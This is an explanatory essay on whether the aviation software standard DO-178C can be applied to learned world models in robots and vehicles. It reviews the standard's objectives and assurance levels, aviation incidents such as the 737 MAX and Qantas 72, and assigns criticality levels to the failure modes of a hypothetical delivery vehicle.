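# Whether the flight-software standard DO-178C can be applied to learned world models in robots and vehicles

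## What DO-178C requires and what a learned world model is

Civil aviation authorities use DO-178C to decide whether to accept the software in an aircraft. The standard sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and lists the evidence that the developer must produce for each level. A learned world model is a neural network trained on data to predict how a machine's surroundings will change in response to an action. Developers of robots and self-driving vehicles use world models to compare possible actions before the machine takes one, and as simulators for training and testing the component that does the driving.

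*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) surveys how world models fail and how attackers can exploit them, and argues that they need "the same rigour as flight-control software or medical devices". The argument rests on three properties of world models. A world model makes predictions from its own predictions, so errors can grow with each step. It represents the situation as numbers with no direct physical meaning, which makes it hard to audit. Another component acts on its output, so a wrong prediction can make a heavy machine move wrongly. Parmar therefore argues that engineers should audit the training data, the internal representations and the prediction machinery separately, as well as testing the finished machine from outside.

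These are good reasons to want more evidence, but they don't establish what kind is needed. The comparison with flight control appears only in the abstract, and DO-178C appears nowhere in the paper or its 61 references. For governance, Parmar draws on the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and on the EU's AI Act, and offers a checklist of thresholds only as starting points. The proposal therefore doesn't define "the same rigour", which for aviation software means meeting the objectives of DO-178C at the level that fits the hazard. An assessor can test the proposal by going through those objectives and asking whether the maker of a world model could meet each one, offer something equivalent, or do neither.

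### Who publishes the standard and who accepts it

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, write DO-178C jointly, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The series goes back to 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 introduced the five levels in use today, and the current edition, from December 2011, updates that rewrite. Pothon (2012) recounts in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee wanted to modernise the text "without raising the bar", because the older edition already struck a fair balance between effort and confidence.

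Neither body is a regulator. Before an aircraft design can enter service, an aviation authority must issue a type certificate confirming that it meets the airworthiness requirements. DO-178C is one way to show that the software meets them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is not a regulation, but a company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects, including by satisfying every objective for the level of its software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise accepts DO-178C in its counterpart to the circular, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), but an applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software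 safety and the agency approves it for the product in question.

So aviation rules allow other kinds of evidence, but the applicant must show that it is equivalent. This matters because some DO-178C objectives may have no counterpart for a trained network.

The standard is also designed to be independent of technique. Three supplements give guidance on particular techniques: model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs). Pothon notes that the committee could add more supplements without changing the core text. "Model-based" here refers to specifications, such as block diagrams, from which engineers derive code, not to trained networks.

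### Objectives and processes

The basic unit of DO-178C is the objective, a single item that the developer has to show, such as "High-level requirements comply with system requirements." The document also describes activities that would satisfy each objective and the records that would prove it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard, points out that the activities are only suggestions. The objectives are binding, but a company may plan different activities if the certification authority agrees.

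DO-178C's objectives fall under six processes. Suppose an aircraft's flaps, the movable surfaces at the back of the wing, must not extend above a certain airspeed.

- **Planning** produces five documents: a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out for the authority how the company means to comply, and separate plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.
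- **Development** turns the system requirement about the flaps into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, then into source code, and finally into the executable program on the aircraft's computer.
- **Verification** compares each of these layers with the one above it. Engineers review the requirements and the code, test the executable with normal and abnormal inputs, and then check the tests themselves, for instance by measuring how much of the code they exercised.
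- **Configuration management** gives every version of every item a label, records problems, controls changes and keeps an archive. It extends to the development tools, since another version of a compiler can turn the same source into slightly different code.
- **Quality assurance** checks that the team followed its plans.
- **Certification liaison** is the dealing with the authority, which agrees to the plan and receives a summary of what the company did.

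Traceability connects development and verification through recorded links, which run from the flap requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it, and back. A requirement that nobody implemented shows up as a missing link, as does code that serves no requirement.

None of this directly establishes that the aircraft is safe. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway found that DO-178C implicitly assumes that, within the standard's constraints, justified confidence that the software is correct is enough for confidence that it does not contribute to unsafe conditions. "Correct" means that the software does what its requirements state. The assumption therefore depends on a separate safety process for the whole aircraft, in which engineers identify hazards and write requirements to address them. If the flap requirement names the wrong airspeed, the software can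 satisfy every objective and still extend the flaps when it should not. This dependence on requirements is a problem for a world model, because its developers supply examples of behaviour instead of the rules a flight-software team would write.

### The five levels

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, also called the design assurance level (DAL). The aircraft's safety process sets this level before DO-178C work begins, based on the worst effect a failure could have.

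| Level | Failure category | What such a failure could do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Greatly reduce safety; cause serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 |
| C | Major | Significantly reduce the safety margin or add to the crew's workload; cause discomfort or minor injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly reduce the safety margin; cause inconvenience | 26 |
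| E | No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety | 0 |

Holloway gives 63 objectives for level C, while *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, a supplier to the industry, gives 62. The smaller number looks right. Holloway and Graydon list seven objectives that level B adds to level C: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether items are verifiable, and one on test coverage of decisions in the code. Subtracting these from level B's 69 objectives leaves 62.

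Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, but moving from C to A adds only nine. At level D, the developer mainly has to show that the executable program meets its high-level requirements, and the tests need only cover those requirements. Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements and source code, and requires the developer to measure which statements the tests reached. At levels B and A, more of the checks must be done by someone other than the author of the item being checked.

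For a trained network, the boundary between levels D and C probably matters most. Below level C, an assessor can treat the software almost as a closed box with stated requirements. From level C upward, the standard depends on readable layers between the requirements and the running program, and it is far from clear what those layers would be in a world model.

### The parts of a world model

Researchers in computer vision, robotics and video generation use the term "world model" for very different systems, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026). The paper's own definition centres on compressing the way physical states change into a form that a computer of limited size can handle. A narrower, functional definition is more useful for an assessor. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers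 learned models that predict the consequences of actions and supply those predictions for planning, learning, simulation or safety assessment. A network that only labels the objects in a camera image falls outside this definition unless a system uses its output as the state from which it makes decisions over time.

Most such systems have an **encoder**, which condenses the history of sensor readings and past actions into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Usually no single number in the list stands for anything as definite as "distance to the kerb".

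The **dynamics model** predicts the next latent state. In symbols:

z(t+1) ~ p(z | z(t), a(t))

Here t counts time steps, z(t) is the latent state at step t, and a(t) is the action the machine would take at that step. The probability distribution p(z | z(t), a(t)) assigns a probability to each possible next state z, given the current state and action. The sign ~ means "drawn from", so z(t+1) is one sample from the distribution. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and repeated samples should show both outcomes in about the right proportion. Training shapes p by adjusting the network's weights. Some world models skip the sampling and give a single prediction.

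The spread of p can reflect chance in the world, as with the pedestrian, or a lack of training data for the situation. But when training data is lacking, p can also be narrow and wrong.

**Prediction heads** are small networks that use the latent state to predict a reward for progress, a penalty for danger, the chance that the episode ends in a collision, and sometimes an image of the scene.

A **rollout** is a chain of the dynamics model's predictions. The encoder computes z(0) from real sensor data. The dynamics model then predicts z(1) from z(0) and the first planned action, z(2) from z(1) and the second action, and so on through the plan. The rollout uses no new observations after z(0), so errors in each state carry into all later states. Parmar ran a small experiment on how far the effect of a single disturbed observation carries through a rollout.

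The latent state may omit facts that safety depends on. Wang and colleagues describe it as a statistic of the history that is adequate for some questions and inadequate for others. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a child may have just walked behind a parked van. If training mostly rewarded progress along the road, the encoder may produce nearly the same latent state as it would if the child had never been there, and even an otherwise accurate rollout cannot recover the missing information.

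The program that runs a world model can be short and ordinary, since it mostly multiplies and adds arrays of numbers. Engineers could write requirements for it, trace them and test them much as they would for software that controls the flaps. But the behaviour that matters comes from the model's weights, of which there may be billions. The closest thing to them in DO-178C is the parameter data item, a file that changes what a program does without changing its code. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) gives configuration tables as the example. One of the standard's objectives is that such a file be "correct and complete". An engineer can compare each entry in a configuration table with a requirement, but there is no such requirement for an individual weight in a network.

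### World models in 2026

Wang and colleagues sort current designs into five families. The families overlap, and one system can belong to several.

| Family | What it predicts | Examples | Concern for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state-space | The next latent state and the reward | PlaNet, Dreamer | Compression may remove a hazard or make it hard to find |
| Task-oriented | Only what planning towards a goal needs | MuZero, TD-MPC2 | Facts that matter for safety but not for the task may be missing |
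| Observation-generative | Future images or video | Genie, RoboDreamer | Realistic pictures can hide wrong physics |
| Object-centric and spatial | Objects, their paths, the space they occupy | OccWorld | Geometry is easier to inspect, but rare or hidden objects may be absent |
| Hybrid | The future together with an action or a score | Models that share weights with the policy | Prediction and choice can fail together |

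Learned world models vary widely in scale and purpose. DreamerV3, a latent state-space design, learned more than 150 different tasks with one algorithm, and the related DayDreamer learned on physical robots. Genie and the driving model GAIA-1 have billions of parameters and produce video that responds to actions. Parmar reports that developers of driving systems use such models to simulate rare traffic situations.

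Training data increasingly comes from the internet. The Physical Intelligence Team describe starting with a vast stock of public video, moving to a smaller set that is filtered and partly synthetic, and ending with a small amount of data from real robot tasks. They favour this approach because they think a model can generalise only as well as the diversity of its training data allows, and no fleet of robots can record as much variety as the public has already filmed. An assessor would therefore be examining data that was mostly gathered without a particular machine or requirement in mind.

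### Three uses, and one vehicle that combines them

The same network can do three different jobs, and an assessor has to distinguish them because DO-178C treats the equivalent jobs in flight software differently from one another.

A world model can help choose actions while the machine runs. A planner proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the machine carries out the best one. An error here can affect the wheels or arm within a fraction of a second. The counterpart in an aircraft is airborne software, to which DO-178C's software levels apply.

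A world model can also be used to **train a policy**, the component that chooses the actions. The policy learns from simulated experience and may never use the world model once it is in service. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy can still retain the biases of that experience. In flight software, the closest equivalent to a world model used this way is a development tool such as a compiler.

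Finally, developers can use it to **test a policy** by running the policy in simulation and counting failures. The model then controls no hardware, but a release decision may depend on its results. A learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises, whereas one built from physical equations has explicit assumptions about where the equations hold. The learned model's counterpart in aviation is a verification tool. Aviation rules require a tool of either kind to be qualified, using evidence about the tool itself, if it replaces or reduces a process and nobody verifies its output.

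A model that predicts well is not necessarily fit for any of these jobs. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an article from the University of York, that operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often lie outside the model. For example, a network may predict traffic well in fog but contain no information about whether the vehicle should drive in fog.

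In a hypothetical driverless delivery vehicle on city streets, an encoder turns the latest camera and radar data into a latent state ten times a second. The policy proposes candidate manoeuvres, such as keeping straight on, braking, or steering around an obstacle. For each candidate, the world model produces a two-second rollout of 20 steps, each a tenth of a second long. The prediction heads estimate progress and the chance of a collision along each rollout, and the policy picks the candidate with the best score. The vehicle carries out the first tenth of a second of that manoeuvre, discards the rest, and starts again with new sensor data.

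At 30 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers only about 17 metres in two seconds. But it makes 36,000 choices in an hour of driving, and each candidate it considers per choice adds 720,000 single-step predictions to that hour, so a person can check only a tiny fraction of them.

The maker also trained the driving policy inside this world model and tests it there before each release. Suppose the model's training data contained few streets where a parked van hid a pedestrian, so the model tends to predict a clear road beyond any van. During training, the policy passed vans at full speed thousands of times without being penalised. The same manoeuvre produced no collisions in the pre-release tests. On the street, the model's rollouts give passing at full speed a better score than slowing down. The same gap in the data therefore affects the policy's training, its testing and the choice of manoeuvre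 on the road.

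## What the safety record of flight software shows

People who want to apply DO-178C to AI usually point to aviation's safety record. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026), who propose a statistical certificate for neural networks, write that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. They cite *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), in which John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made a more limited claim. He wrote that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error", but in the same sentence he mentioned lesser accidents and incidents and limited the good record to airlines and airspace that meet North American and western European standards. Rushby then questions how much of the record is due to the standard.

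The words "in passenger service" exclude test flights, such as the one that destroyed an Airbus A330 in June 1994. "Software error" is ambiguous. On 26 October 2018 Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant, repeated the claim on a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied that it depends on what counts as a software fault (quoted in Daniels, 2018, *A small taste of what we're up against*). If software follows a specification that allows dangerous behaviour and the aircraft crashes, some engineers would call that a software fault and others would not. This ambiguity took on practical importance three days after Daniels's post, when the first of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

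The most useful wording was published after those crashes, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write there that there have been "no accidents of modern aircraft due to failures" of verification. They attribute the failures to requirements validation, the separate step of checking that the requirements are the right ones. This wording at least specifies verification, which is the part of the work that DO-178C covers. Much of the record built up under DO-178A and DO-178B, so the claim describes the family of standards more than the current edition.

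### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS was supposed to act when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two vanes to measure that angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a false reading from that vane alone could trigger it. FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues.

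Boeing's engineers had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the extension. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) also lists protections that MCAS lacked, such as a comparison between sensors or a limit on how far it could move the controls. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and stop a false activation, and had carried over its assumptions about their reactions from earlier aircraft without formally validating them.

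Boeing had evidence against those assumptions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and found the outcome catastrophic. A typical reaction took about four seconds. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, but MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight.

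DO-178C was not meant to catch the MCAS failures, because they lay in the system requirements and in the hazard assessment behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby call MCAS a typical but egregious case of failed requirements validation. The House committee's report has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements", so it's too simple to say that MCAS just did as specified. But a function can miss a broad design requirement even when its code meets every software requirement that engineers derived from it.

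The display software on the same aircraft fits the usual claim less well. Boeing required it to alert the crew when the two vanes disagreed. In a statement that ASDNews (2019) reproduced, Boeing said its engineers found in 2017 that the software "did not correctly meet the AOA Disagree alert requirements". The supplier's software tied the alert to an optional angle-of-attack indicator, so the alert worked only on aircraft that had the indicator. Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA about the problem until after the Lion Air crash, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

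By Boeing's own account, the delivered software did not meet a requirement. DO-178C is meant to catch that, since even level D requires the developer to show that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Boeing maintained that the alert was supplementary and unnecessary for safe flight. Indonesia's investigators counted its absence among nine contributing factors (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and AVweb's *Lion Air* summarises their finding that the alert "wasn't correctly enabled". The claim that no fatal accident has been due to a failure of verification therefore holds only if "due to" means "mainly caused by", and an assessor should quote it in that weaker form.

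### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia suddenly pitched down. At least 110 of its 303 passengers and nine of its 12 crew were injured, many when they hit the cabin ceiling or fittings. The investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is one of the most detailed public accounts of how certified flight software can go wrong.

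ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) describes an aircraft with three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack and other flight data. The flight control computers averaged the angle of attack from the first two units and used the third as a check. If a reading from either of the first two jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading as valid. This worked for a single false spike, but on this flight the first unit sent many, and one was present just as a 1.2-second hold ended. That spike read 50.6 degrees, which gave 26 degrees when averaged with the correct reading. This was far too high for level flight, so the computers put the nose down to prevent a stall, and the aircraft lost 690 feet.

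Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule to fix a different weakness in the same algorithm, which a test flight had exposed in December 1991. The safety assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages. In it, the analysts identified the danger that a false high reading could cause a dive the crew could not counteract. They found only one way this could happen, which was two units failing at once, and calculated that it would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They missed the case of one unit producing two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways its product could fail, and Airbus had never seen them.

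Developers had built this software to the top level of DO-178A. They wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them automatically. This made a mismatch between requirements and code unlikely, and the code did what the algorithm specified.

It is harder to say than with MCAS whether the current standard was meant to catch the flaw. Since DO-178B, developers following the standard have had to test robustness with abnormal inputs and work out how incoming data might fail, but the standard doesn't specify which types of failure to consider. The ATSB thought that systematically checking every kind of input, in each mode of the algorithm and in the transitions between modes, would probably have exposed the problem. It also accepted that testers would not realistically have tried this exact pattern unless somebody had already suspected it.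 The A330 and the related A340 flew more than 28 million hours with the flaw, and this is the only dive it is known to have caused.

### Missing and corrupted data

In the next two cases, the data in the aircraft's computers was at fault. An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six people aboard. Airbus confirmed that three of the four engines had stopped responding normally to the crew's power commands. Reuters reported that suspicion had fallen on the torque calibration data, which an engine's computer needs to interpret its measurements of the twisting force on the propeller shaft. Somebody had accidentally wiped this data from three engines while installing software on the ground. Reuters also reported that the crew would get no warning until the aircraft was in the air.

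The code may have been sound. DO-178C could still have helped, because it requires a controlled process for loading software and has an objective that parameter data be correct and complete. But preventing a factory mistake on one aircraft is mainly a job for production control, and a rule that an engine must not start without its calibration data belongs in the system requirements. The crash also falls outside the usual claim because it happened on a test flight of a military aircraft.

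In late November 2025, Airbus called for urgent changes to about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had briefly pitched down without a command, and several people needed hospital treatment. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspect component was the elevator and aileron computer, and most aircraft were fixed by restoring an earlier version of that computer's software.

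Radiation flipping a bit in memory is a hardware event, and DO-178C does not cover hardware. But the remedy suggests that the older software handled such events better than the newer version. If the newer version had no requirement to detect or correct the corrupted value, its code could have passed every DO-178C check. If it had that requirement and did not meet it, verification failed. Airbus's announcement did not rule out either possibility, so this case should not count for or against the standard.

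### Why the record is good

Even a spotless safety record would not show that DO-178C produced it, because the standard has never been tested separately from the other features of aviation that may contribute to safety. Thomas (2018), replying to Daniels on the same mailing list, noted that an aircraft maker's survival depends on avoiding crashes, that investigators examine every lost airliner in great detail, and that manufacturers invest heavily in designs that tolerate single-component failures. Rushby adds that airliners resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow-changing standard can keep up. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and the aircraft makers have traditionally supervised them closely.

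Pilots can also keep software failures out of the accident record by recovering from them. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up near Perth because its software had started using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) takes this as a sign that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose.

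Almost no direct measurements are available to settle the question. Daniels found no public figures for the defect rate of level A software or for the effect of any single objective. He cites an analysis by Andy German in which automatic inspection of source code found no significant difference in anomalies between levels A and B. This is limited evidence against the standard, because in DO-178B the two levels differed by only one objective and by how many checks needed independence. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D, while another would verify it to level C, then B, then A. Both teams would record the defects they found and the effort they spent.

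Rushby tried to work out how much the standard would have to contribute to explain the record. The starting point is an inequality:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Software is "imperfect" here if it contains a flaw that would eventually cause a safety failure. Aircraft certification treats the second factor as 1, so the standard can reduce the failure rate only through the first. If the absence of crashes proved a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, the chance that a level A program contains a dangerous flaw would also have to be about one in a billion. Rushby doubted this. Software had already been involved in several incidents after far fewer than a billion hours of use, which suggested a real failure rate nearer one in ten million per hour, or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive whole-system testing, for which developers claim no credit under the standard,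 and that alone might push the second factor below one in 1,000. On those figures, DO-178B need only reduce the chance of a dangerous flaw to one in 10,000. The numbers are rough and Rushby skips some technicalities, but they show how a very good safety record is compatible with a fairly modest contribution from the standard.

The record is still strong evidence for the practice as a whole. JATR put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and modern airliners depend heavily on software. Despite these doubts, Rushby concluded that the standard seems effective, probably because its rules rest on experience and people apply them conscientiously.

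Rushby found that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming mistakes. Programming mistakes do cause failures in ordinary software. Daniels gives the example of a stray line of code that stopped Apple's software from checking security certificates. If such mistakes were common in aircraft, the thorough investigations that Thomas describes ought to have found more of them. This pattern supports DO-178C, but redundancy could also explain it. Aircraft often carry redundant computers with differently written software, which can outvote a programming mistake in one computer but not a bad requirement that they all share.

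This uncertainty is a reason for caution in adapting the standard. Daniels worried that companies trying to save money would drop objectives that seemed unnecessary, without knowing which ones had kept aircraft safe. A world model developer who drops the objectives that a neural network can't meet takes the same risk, usually without the protection of aviation's trained pilots or its decades of slow change.

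### What a world model takes over

In Bloomfield and Rushby's outline, safety engineering begins with a description of the environment, which they also call a "world model". For an autopilot, it covers aerodynamics, weather, the people involved, and the sensors, including how and how often they fail. Engineers write it down, and other engineers challenge it. Most of the failures above began with errors in this description or in the requirements that depend on it. The designers of MCAS were wrong about how pilots would react, and the A330's designers were wrong about what data a faulty sensor could send.

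A learned world model takes over that part of the work. The shortage of hidden pedestrians in the delivery vehicle's training data is the same kind of gap as the missing entry in the sensor manufacturer's list of failures. Once Airbus knew about the repeated spikes, it could identify the faulty assumption, redesign the algorithm, and check the algorithms that process other flight data for the same weakness. It found several more limitations, none of them significant. The vehicle's maker could collect more footage of vans and retrain the network, but it has no list of the network's other assumptions to check.

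Verification, which aviation does well, is also harder for learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which they call "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". Applying DO-178C only to the program that runs the network would guard against coding errors, which have caused few of aviation's known failures. It would not check the learned assumptions about pedestrians, vans and faulty sensors.

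## Assigning a criticality level to a world model

An assessor can't tell which DO-178C objectives apply to a world model until a safety assessment of the whole machine has assigned the model a level. For an airliner, three documents cover that assessment. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) defines how severe each kind of failure is and how rare it has to be. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including the validation of their requirements. It leaves software to DO-178C and the details of the safety assessment to a companion volume, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023).

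The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the active circular that recognises ARP4754, still names the 2010 edition, so an applicant should agree on the edition with the authority. A vehicle maker has more freedom. SAE International notes that the ARP4761A processes may be used in many applications outside aviation.

### The aviation procedure

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft has to do, regardless of how it will be built, and the ways each function could fail. For the flaps, the failures would include not extending, extending at too high an airspeed, and extending on only one wing. The engineers then rate the effect of each failure on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else, considering the phase of flight and the weather. The FAA wants this done early in the design and updated as the design changes.

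The rating sets a limit on how often the failure may occur, as an average over all the hours that all aircraft of the type will fly:

- 10^-5 per flight hour (one in 100,000) for a major failure
- 10^-7 (one in 10 million) for a hazardous one
- 10^-9 (one in a billion) for a catastrophic one

A catastrophic outcome must also never follow from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

The rating also sets the assurance level of the function, which then passes down to the software that performs it. The software gets a level instead of a failure rate because nobody can test a complex, integrated system in every state, so disciplined development takes the place of measurement. The FAA applies its figures only to "statistically controllable" contributors, which do not include programming mistakes. When Levy and Perl write that a function such as flight control must meet the limit of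 10^-9 per hour, that limit therefore does not apply to the software itself, though readers could easily think it does.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, the British authority certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10^-7 per hour for all system failures. Analysing every hazard to prove this total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave 10^-9 each. The figure does not apply to all aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that EASA's rules for vertical take-off aircraft apply it specifically to the "Enhanced" category.

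The number is based on an old estimate of airliner accidents and a guess about how many ways an airliner can fail catastrophically, so it is hard to apply to road vehicles. The criticality levels transfer much more easily because they depend only on how bad the outcome is.

### Three wrong predictions in the delivery vehicle

The hypothetical delivery vehicle has to follow its route, keep clear of people and objects, and stop when necessary. Its world model contributes to all of these, but its potential failures may still fit a short list. The FAA offers a precedent in systems that predict windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Such a system may contain complex software, yet its potential failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

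The same approach works for the vehicle if the assessor groups wrong predictions by what they make the vehicle do, since a wrong prediction that changes no manoeuvre causes no harm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests identifying the ones that matter by keeping the task and the candidate actions fixed, adding or removing one credible future, and checking whether the ranking of the actions changes.

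**The model predicts that an occupied lane is clear.** The rollout for driving straight on shows good progress and no collision, so the policy chooses it and the vehicle hits whoever is in the lane. Aviation would class the death of one pedestrian as hazardous, since that class includes fatal injuries to a small number of people. But the circular defines catastrophic as two or more deaths, and groups of people often use city crossings, so this failure should start at level A.

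**The model ignores the effect of braking.** It puts the pedestrian in the right place but predicts the same two seconds whether or not the vehicle brakes. If both rollouts end in a collision, braking slows progress without any predicted benefit, so the policy has no basis for choosing to brake. Both rollouts might instead end safely because of the training data. Drivers nearly always brake for a person ahead, so recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of what happens when they don't. Ma and colleagues note that such data show outcomes only for actions somebody took. A model could learn from them that people in the road don't get hit, whatever the vehicle does. This failure also belongs at level A.

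**The model predicts a hazard that is absent.** The vehicle brakes hard, and a car close behind might run into it. At city speed this might cause minor injuries, which would make the failure major and level C. A motorcyclist could be seriously hurt, though, which would make it hazardous and level B. Level B is the safer initial rating, although a maker with good evidence about such collisions could argue for C. The vehicle might also steer around the imaginary obstacle, but it would hit something only if the model also wrongly predicted that the next lane was clear, and that failure is already rated level A.

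| Wrong prediction | What the vehicle does | Worst credible effect | Initial level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane that is occupied | Keeps going | Several deaths (catastrophic) | A |
| Braking makes no difference | Fails to brake | Several deaths (catastrophic) | A |
| Hazard that is absent | Brakes hard without cause | Serious injury to a following rider (hazardous) | B |

The same weights produce all three predictions, so the maker can't develop one part of the network to level A and another to level B. The whole network starts at level A, though a separate safety system around it might later justify a lower level. This rating applies to the copy that runs in the vehicle. A model used only for training or testing would go through tool qualification instead.

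### Where the procedure strains

Aviation engineers can rate a failure as less severe if the crew would notice it and respond. The FAA allows this only if the applicant verifies that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Boeing relied on pilots in this way when it assessed MCAS. The delivery vehicle has no crew. A remote operator might be watching, but the vehicle would travel another 33 metres if the operator took four seconds to react, which is the typical time for a pilot in the House committee's account of the 737 MAX. The possibility that a person might step in should therefore not lower any of the ratings above.

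The probability limits are harder to transfer, because a world model's errors depend on the scene. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and that the model's predictions are badly wrong one time in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10^-9 per hour, which appears to meet the catastrophic limit. But the multiplication assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the vans. The correct calculation is:

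P(harm) = P(scene) × P(wrong prediction, given the scene)

If the training data contained few such scenes, the model might be wrong in one in ten of them. The result would then be 10^-4 per hour, or 100,000 times the limit. The FAA warns applicants to check that a condition and a failure are independent before combining their probabilities. It usually expects applicants to assume a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to meet. Parked vans are surely such a condition for a city delivery vehicle, so the maker could take little or no credit for their rarity.

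Averaging over time can also understate the risk. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the circular applies the limit per flight, so a longer flight does not raise the allowed probability. Suppose an eight-hour delivery round passes one school at closing time. Averaging over the round would allow an eight-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure at the school, while the aviation method allows one in a billion.

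The rule against single failures is a bigger problem than any of these numbers. The vehicle makes a new choice ten times a second, but it can repeat the same mistake each time, because every rollout uses the same weights and a gap in the training data can cause errors in all of them. The circular counts failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem for fleets, where copies of one model can fail together across many robots or sites. A vehicle that relied on its world model alone to avoid people would break aviation's rule even if the model had an excellent record.

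Finally, each vehicle failure on the short list can have many causes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes accumulating errors, data unlike the training data, and predictions that violate the laws of physics, any of which could make a blocked lane appear clear. A windshear system predicts one kind of event, so engineers may be able to work through the causes of a missed warning. For a world model, the causes include anything in the street that the training data represented badly. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident of the criticality level while having little idea how often the failure will happen.

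Some harm can't be traced to a single wrong prediction. Ma and colleagues give the example of a slightly assertive merge that causes no collision but sets off a chain of braking further back. Rating failures one at a time would probably miss this kind of harm.

### Why car and machinery levels don't convert

The maker of a delivery vehicle is more likely to know ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, so the letter A marks the most critical software in an aircraft and the least demanding safety level in a car. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, compared the first edition with DO-178C. DO-178C grades software by severity alone, whereas ISO 26262 combines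 three scores:

- **Severity** runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs up to E4, for driving situations that occur often.
- **Controllability** runs up to C3, for events that the driver or other people involved can hardly avoid.

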